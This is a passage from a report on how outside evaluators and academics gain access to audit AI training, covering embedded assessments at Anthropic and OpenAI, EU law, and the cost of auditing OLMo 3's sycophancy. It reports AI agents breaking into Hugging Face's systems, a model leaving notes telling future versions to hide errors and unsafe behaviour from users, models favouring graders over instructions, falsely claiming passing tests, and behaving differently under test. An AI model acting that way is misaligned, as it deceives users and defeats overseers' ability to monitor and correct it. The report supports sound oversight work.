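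One project from that period resembles the supervised retraining described in the previous section. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune them into dangerous ones. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI's staff ran them and outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process after the experts commented and explained why it had rejected some of the suggestions. An audit of preference data could work similarly if the auditor set the conditions of the experiment.

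OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024, the two bodies jointly tested what Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Testers can measure these abilities by querying the model, without access to its training data.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models through their APIs, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy and OpenAI's covered hallucination. Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model it tested from both companies except OpenAI's o3. Each company could have investigated the causes in its own models, but the exchange gave neither access to the other's training.

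### From documents to internal data

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has gradually gained deeper access. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, along with other materials. Reviewers in such an arrangement can find gaps in a company's argument, but the company has already chosen most of the evidence.

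For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It did not have access to training data or graders. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of their private information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims, which were neither central nor firmly established, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions.

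METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw performance data for unreleased models, training compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

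METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusions but little of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It was also free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

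An audit of post-training would probably face the same difficulty, though the study did not concern honesty. The audit's evidence would be training details, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. The public might learn that a set of preference pairs made Claude more sycophantic but not what distinguished those pairs, in which case other developers could not check their own data for the same problem.

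### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI initially allowed two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

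The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were overconfident. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

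METR later said, as The Decoder reports, that investigators looking for root causes should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents. METR also considers it helpful to retrain without parts of the training data and study how the behaviour changes. A six-day visit leaves little time for this counterfactual retraining, even if the company agrees to it.

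### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

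How useful this access is for auditing training depends on what Anthropic's risk assessment staff can do, which the company has not specified. They may be able to open a preference dataset or ask for a training run, or they may mostly work with finished models and reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports Anthropic's claim that embedded evaluators could observe training and examine how it builds its models, which suggests fairly deep access. The ban on access to architecture should matter little for an audit of training, but the ban on access to customer data would be a problem if Anthropic trained on users' reactions.

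Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

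Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. METR does better on funding. It states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluation work, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

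METR's embedded work is separate from the study behind its November findings on the speed of research, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study began well before the new commitment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task, and only some of the tasks concern training.

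Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the four subjects in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers will be able to use relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and see the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards.

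An auditor could use the recorded rewards to find a dishonesty incentive without running the grader. Suppose the records contain eight attempts at one programming task. Two falsely claim that the program passes every test and receive a reward of 1, while six admit that it fails and receive 0. Training would favour the false claims. But if all eight falsely claim success, the records contain no honest report to compare them with. The auditor would have to write one and submit it to the grader, and the published terms don't mention that kind of access.

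METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR query relevant checkpoints from the run, read the model's attempts during training and testing, and see the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess the monitoring systems.

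Auditors restricted to one run could miss a cause that lies earlier in training. For example, an auditor who saw only the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 would have missed the rise in sycophantic agreement during preference tuning.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will begin a six-week pilot in early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI approved or refused. They may not publish results about the internal models, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete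 findings.

Goodfire will use its tools for reading models' internals to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its work on OLMo 3's preference data suggests it is well equipped for this. But it is the least independent of the four, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

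The table compares the published terms. "Not listed" means the terms do not mention an item, so an evaluator might still obtain it on request.

| Arrangement | Models and checkpoints | Training data | Graders | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release at OpenAI, 2025 | Pre-release versions | Not listed | Not listed | Staff fine-tuned gpt-oss and outsiders reviewed the work |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Most capable internal models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
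| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Internal systems, as for risk assessment staff | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not listed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints from training | Relevant datasets | Recorded rewards | Not listed |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run | The model's attempts during the run | Not listed | Not listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models | Transcripts of earlier runs | Not listed | Not listed |
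| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not listed |

### Honesty and training incentives as subjects

Apollo Research's pilot comes closest to the kind of audit that researchers have carried out on OLMo. Apollo plans a separate public report on training incentives. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue, the first of which is that training did not reward subversion.

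However, subversion is a narrower subject than dishonesty. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer when a user objects isn't undermining anyone's control over it. Apollo could truthfully report that OpenAI's training contains no incentive for subversion even if the preference data strongly favoured sycophantic agreement.

Subverting oversight and misleading users overlap when a model conceals its mistakes. According to UA.News, OpenAI earlier reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. If Apollo traced such notes to a reward, it would have found an incentive both to subvert oversight and to mislead.

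Apollo and OpenAI also jointly found that models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over following the user's instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. The study shows that an outside group can compare training checkpoints in a private pipeline and publish a finding about training incentives, but it does not show which component of the training caused the change.

Transluce's pilot explicitly covers deception, but it concerns the quality of OpenAI's tests. Those tests are worth checking because published benchmarks missed the rise in OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement, and OpenAI's tests might have a similar gap. Tracing a behavior to the dataset or reward that caused it would take another investigation.

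OpenAI already collects some of the evidence an auditor would need. *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models hide or misrepresent obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task. It also describes how OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them to investigate how training contributed. An outside auditor could ask for the models' misleading reports, the rewards those reports earned, and the checkpoints from before and after such reports became common.

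### Why the limits exist

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish adds that publishing what sped up its research could show others how to speed up theirs. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

These are stronger reasons to limit what the public sees than to limit what an evaluator sees under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic itself presents deep private access as the solution. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold information even from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

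The dispute over publication began before the November agreements. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence, because the companies choose who examines them.

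Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly complain that it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

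Staff can explain training decisions that aren't recorded in any dataset, but OpenAI lets Apollo speak only to approved employees. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can learn that evidence is missing but not what it was.

Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI concedes METR's task is less extensive than METR had proposed. In October, METR wrote that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones has a stake, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion. He welcomes the agreements as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge.

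OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, which is a reasonable defence of a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues for deeper access, points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and that risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes a clean result on the final checkpoint less reassuring. These are further reasons to judge access arrangements by more than how they handle finished models.

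### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to examine a private model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

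The Commission chooses the experts, which solves one problem of the voluntary arrangements. The documents it can demand must describe the training methods, the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. An official could learn from them that a reward based on users' votes exists. Showing that this reward made the model sycophantic would take experiments, and the Act does not expressly require a company to retrain a model for an evaluator. The Act also does not give academics a general right to examine a model.

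Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers both pretraining and post-training, and developers use it to list the models on the market that generated synthetic data. For a recipe like OLMo 3's, an auditor might learn that Qwen models wrote some of the answers, but would not learn which model wrote the chosen answers and which wrote the rejected ones.

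Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess systemic risks, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code and California's transparency law for frontier AI, covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is the closest to honesty, but it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that wrongly agrees with a user about an exam question.

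In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How useful they are for questions about honesty will depend on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor only confirms that a developer followed its own safety framework, the developer could pass without showing anyone its preference data, unless the framework made a commitment about that data. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on published safety protocols and prompt reports of serious incidents. These documents could lead to an audit of training but could not replace one.

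Two California proposals concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to open their pipelines, but also to prefer lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. Registration could discourage bad auditors, but it would not by itself give good auditors access to a company.

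The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes the commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls and says its four pilots support it. A company could do either without letting anyone examine its preference pairs or reward models.

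## The case for and against academic audits of open recipes

Developers' own staff, independent evaluators, governments and academics could all look for incentives for dishonesty. Academics who work on public recipes can inspect everything and publish what they like, but the models those recipes produce are well behind the frontier. The other groups can get closer to the models people use, but each gives up some independence or freedom to publish.

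### Who could do the work

| | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Everything, on the models that matter | Low | Know the pipeline best | Can test before release | The employer decides |
| Independent evaluators | What the developer agrees to | Depends on funding and the need for future access | Experienced in testing models, with less practice in tracing causes | Weeks to months | Usually subject to redactions, sometimes to approval |
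| Governments | Legal powers in the EU, cooperation with companies in the US | Free of the company, exposed to politics | Mostly weapons and cyber risks | Depends on procedure and staffing | Limited by confidentiality |
| Academics on open recipes | Everything, on weaker models | High | Strong on experiments, with little view of frontier practice | Months | Full |

A developer's staff could run the teacher-swap experiment on their own preference data without asking anyone. Whether they do depends on how much the company values testing. OpenAI had all the access it needed before its GPT-4o update, but its release tests did not cover sycophancy.

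Government testers have a different weakness. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), its director resigned after three months, and the official who oversees it became acting director. In June 2026, CAISI's parent department also temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. A company in that position may hesitate to show the government more than it has to.

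Academics are slow by industry standards. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, and Blank and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Columbia, published their audit nine months later. Academia and industry also overlap. The company Goodfire forecast the effects of OLMo 3's preference data, and one of the main authors is also a professor at UC San Diego.

### What public audits add

The main advantage of a public audit is that people who doubt the result can check it. Blank and colleagues released their code, and by November 2026 two other papers had examined the same preference data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* agreed that the data contains hardly any visible sycophancy. It then examined whether changing the learning signal could keep the gains in ability without the sycophancy, which is a more promising question than how to find the bad examples.

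*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the focus on preference data. It notes that OLMo 3 7B trains on its 2.15 million SFT examples twice and its 260,000 preference pairs once, or about 17 SFT examples for every preference pair. The paper also measures the difference between each chosen answer and its rejected partner along a direction in the model's activations that represents sycophancy. Over 1,553 OLMo 3 pairs, the average difference was 0.020 and the median was zero, so in the typical pair the chosen answer is neither more nor less sycophantic than the rejected one by this measure.

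Neither observation overturns the retraining result. Sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO despite the smaller exposure, and reversing the labels on the Qwen pairs nearly eliminated it. One would also expect a median of zero if the pairs teach the behaviour through some feature other than visible sycophancy. But the objection is specific enough for anyone to test with the same files. If the same dispute arose over a private pipeline, outsiders would have to decide which team to trust.

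Working on open recipes also lets auditors make their mistakes before their limited time inside a company begins. An evaluator with six weeks of access can start from the OLMo studies' findings on objections, filtering and teachers instead of spending that time rediscovering them.

The OLMo 3 audit also gives EU regulators a concrete reason to ask which models wrote the chosen answers and which wrote the rejected ones. Their template for training-data summaries does not make this distinction.

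Developers can also adopt a published fix, and a fix to an open recipe may spread because other projects reuse the recipe's data and methods. Nathan Lambert, who organised the Tülu 3 project, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the OLMo team settled on a method very similar to that of Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B as teachers. He also mentions that Tinker, a Thinking Machines product, uses the Tülu 3 dataset as an example. Flaws spread the same way, so an audit of one recipe can warn the makers of several models.

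### What an audit costs

The largest savings come from DPO, which is cheap to repeat. None of the OLMo 3 studies reports the cost of a single 7B run on the full preference dataset, but it can be estimated. Suppose each of the 260,000 pairs contains two answers of 1,000 tokens, including the prompt. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, and the frozen reference model adds two more, so the total is

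$$8 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (5.2 \times 10^8) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

An Nvidia H100 processor working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so it would need about 20 hours. Real runs lose time to uneven answer lengths, communication between processors and restarts. Allowing five times as long gives 100 H100-hours, which would cost $200 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

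Published measurements are consistent with this estimate. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that a series of DPO runs for Llama 3 8B on OLMo 3's preference data took 771 H100-hours in total. If each run used the full dataset, a single run can't have taken longer than that. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives 4,169 hours for all the post-training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which includes SFT and reinforcement learning as well as DPO.

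Blank and colleagues trained their 15 students with different teachers on the delta-learning half of the data, so each run should take about 50 hours.

| Work | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO run at 7B | 100 | $200 | Estimate |
| 15 students on half of the pairs | 750 | $1,500 | Estimate |
| The same 15, with three random seeds each | 2,250 | $4,500 | Estimate |
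| All post-training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 4,169 | $8,300 | Measured |
| All post-training of OLMo 3 7B Think | 10,046 | $20,000 | Measured |
| All post-training of OLMo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | $193,000 | Measured |
| OLMo 3 7B base model | 246,513 | $493,000 | Measured |
| All final OLMo 3 runs | 1,485,329 | $2.97 million | Measured |

Even if all 15 runs had each taken the full 771 hours, they would have cost about $23,000. Generating the answers adds little to that. The nine teachers have about 102 billion weights in total, and generating 125,000 answers of 1,000 tokens from each would take roughly 70 hours at a tenth of an H100's peak speed. Salaries probably cost more than the computing.

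Judging by these figures, repeating the teacher-swap study with more seeds would probably be cheap, but audits of reinforcement learning will be harder for academics to afford. Post-training the 32B Think model took almost 14 times as many processor hours as the 7,128 used for its Instruct sibling, mainly because the Think model has to write many long answers during reinforcement learning.

Academics can afford the audit only because someone else has paid for the model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of OLMo 3 32B Think at $2.75 million, from 56 days on 1,024 processors. That excludes most of the experiments that led to the final recipe. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites an internal estimate that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort. If that held for OLMo 3, the final runs would account for the remaining 18 percent, and the total would be

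$$\frac{\$2.97 \text{ million}}{0.18} \approx \$16.5 \text{ million,}$$

or about 11,000 times the estimated cost of training the 15 students.

### The case against

Findings about open recipes age quickly. Lambert, who has since left Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that open post-training has seldom been so far behind the leading laboratories, and that the gap is growing. He says other laboratories are advancing fast in training on long tasks with tools and in on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The OLMo 3 recipe was a year old by the time the two follow-up papers on the model's sycophancy appeared.

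Some audit findings will stay relevant longer than others. Few people in 2028 will care how many preference pairs it took to make OLMo 3 sycophantic. DPO amplifies differences between two teachers because of its loss function, so that finding will remain relevant as long as developers train on pairs that contrast two teachers' responses, though outsiders don't know whether frontier developers do this.

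A more basic objection is that a developer can run the same experiment on the model it deploys. If OpenAI swapped the labels on its own preference data, the result would apply directly to ChatGPT, while the OLMo result only suggests that the experiment is worth running. On this view, a talented researcher does more good inside a company or with an embedded evaluator. Lambert accepts that some research needs a large company's computing resources, but thinks many people can do more good elsewhere. He has built his career on open models, so he is hardly neutral, but the GPT-4o case partly supports him. OpenAI could have measured the problem and didn't, so access is not enough if nobody has made the case for a particular test.

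Open recipes may also lack the incentives that should worry people most, such as rewards based on users' votes. Academics could add such a reward to OLMo 3's training and measure its effect. Realistic votes would be hard to collect, because paid raters who know they are in a study may react differently from a lonely or angry user at home.

Finally, companies may admire a demonstration on OLMo but still keep their own pipelines closed. Anthropic and OpenAI opened up somewhat in autumn 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, but there is no sign that findings about OLMo influenced them. A company might conclude from the OLMo studies that openness mainly gives critics something to find. Ai2, by contrast, advertises outside audits as a benefit of its approach, but it has no commercial chatbot to protect.

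### Whether findings have changed practice

If audits of open recipes improve training, we should sometimes see developers change a recipe in response. The clearest example has little to do with honesty. After the studies of spurious rewards raised the suspicion that models had trained on test questions, Ettinger and colleagues released a separate dataset for reinforcement learning on the base model, with material that overlapped with the model's earlier training data removed. They cite those studies as the reason. But the finding did not come entirely from outside, since Rulin Shao, the first author of *Spurious Rewards*, is also an author of OLMo 3.

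Ai2 has also responded publicly to Goodfire's audit, which found that preference training made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests. In a September 2026 post, Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual preference pairs and tested changes that might reduce it. The post presents the audit as a success for openness but announces no correction to the preference data or to OLMo 3.

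Timing may explain this. Ai2 published OLMo 3 before any of these audits and hasn't released a new general chat model in the family since OLMo 3.1, so it has had no obvious occasion to use the findings. The next full recipe will be a better test. If it again pairs a strong teacher with a weak one and includes no test of how the model reacts to bare objections, the audits will have had little effect even on the developer most open to them.

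Frontier developers have responded to other kinds of outside pressure, as OpenAI did after the complaints about GPT-4o and the outside review of its gpt-oss tests, but none appears to have publicly credited an audit of an open recipe with a change to its training data. That is only weak evidence that these audits have no influence, because a company that had replaced its teacher models would have little reason to announce it.

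### Dependence on Ai2

Nearly all the audits of post-training described so far used Ai2's models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and his own company and later his estate paid for most of its work. Allen left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main backer.

In August 2025 Ai2 won its largest outside award, $152 million over five years to build open models for scientific research, with about $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. The award averages about $30 million a year, almost twice the estimated computing cost of OLMo 3, but it also has to support multimodal models and work with four universities. Ai2 brought the project's new computing cluster online in May 2026.

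The institute has had a difficult year despite the award. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", but said that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded and that work on OLMo would continue. Later that month, GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its annual support for Ai2 with funding that Ai2 would apply for project by project. GeekWire's sources expected the fund to favour applications of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

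GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 employees, including the core of the OLMo team, had joined Microsoft. Lambert writes that he never got another large post-training project going after OLMo 3. Losing experienced staff threatens honesty audits more directly than a lack of processors does, because building preference data takes experience.

There are also signs that Ai2 will continue its work on OLMo. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, has returned to lead it. Ai2 designed its new training code, Olmo-core 3, for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This design suggests that Ai2 intends to train more large models. It also published the data and code behind its research agent DR Tulu 2. But many items on Ai2's news page since August are about cancer research, satellite data, robots and climate. Bishop (2026) reports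 in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for climate modelling. Such funding keeps Ai2 running but doesn't pay for a successor to OLMo 3's preference data.

If the releases stopped, researchers could still run most of the experiments proposed here on their copies of OLMo 3. But they could no longer study newer training methods with public data, and over time their results would describe a kind of model that nobody builds any more. Other open projects could fill part of the gap, especially K2 Horizon if its post-training data turns out to be complete.

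Universities could also build a new post-training recipe on an existing base model. Training the base model took about 98 percent of the processor hours behind OLMo 3 7B Instruct, so a group that reused it could repeat the final post-training for less than $10,000. Experiments would multiply that cost, but a research grant could still cover it. Lambert says he would like to help open post-training catch up, though he isn't sure he will manage it this year.

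### Priorities for honesty research

Ai2's backers have said little about honesty. In their statements about the new cluster, officials from the NSF and Nvidia stress reproducible science and wider access to computing. Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, comes closer to the topic in an interview Ai2 published in May 2026. He lists understanding how models behave and making them more reliable among the institute's priorities, and complains that too much of this work happens out of public view.

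Blank and colleagues want developers to consider that a preference-tuning method can work against alignment even when the data looks harmless. Goodfire's researchers argue that safety research needs fully open systems as realistic test cases.

The estimates above suggest that a funder could answer some of the open questions inexpensively. One is whether a larger student learns sycophancy from the Qwen pairs as readily as a 7B model does. The argument that the finding applies to frontier models is weakest on this point. If compute grows in proportion to model size, training a 32B model on half of the pairs would take about 230 H100-hours. Training OLMo 3 32B three times with the labels in each direction would then cost about $2,700 in processor time.
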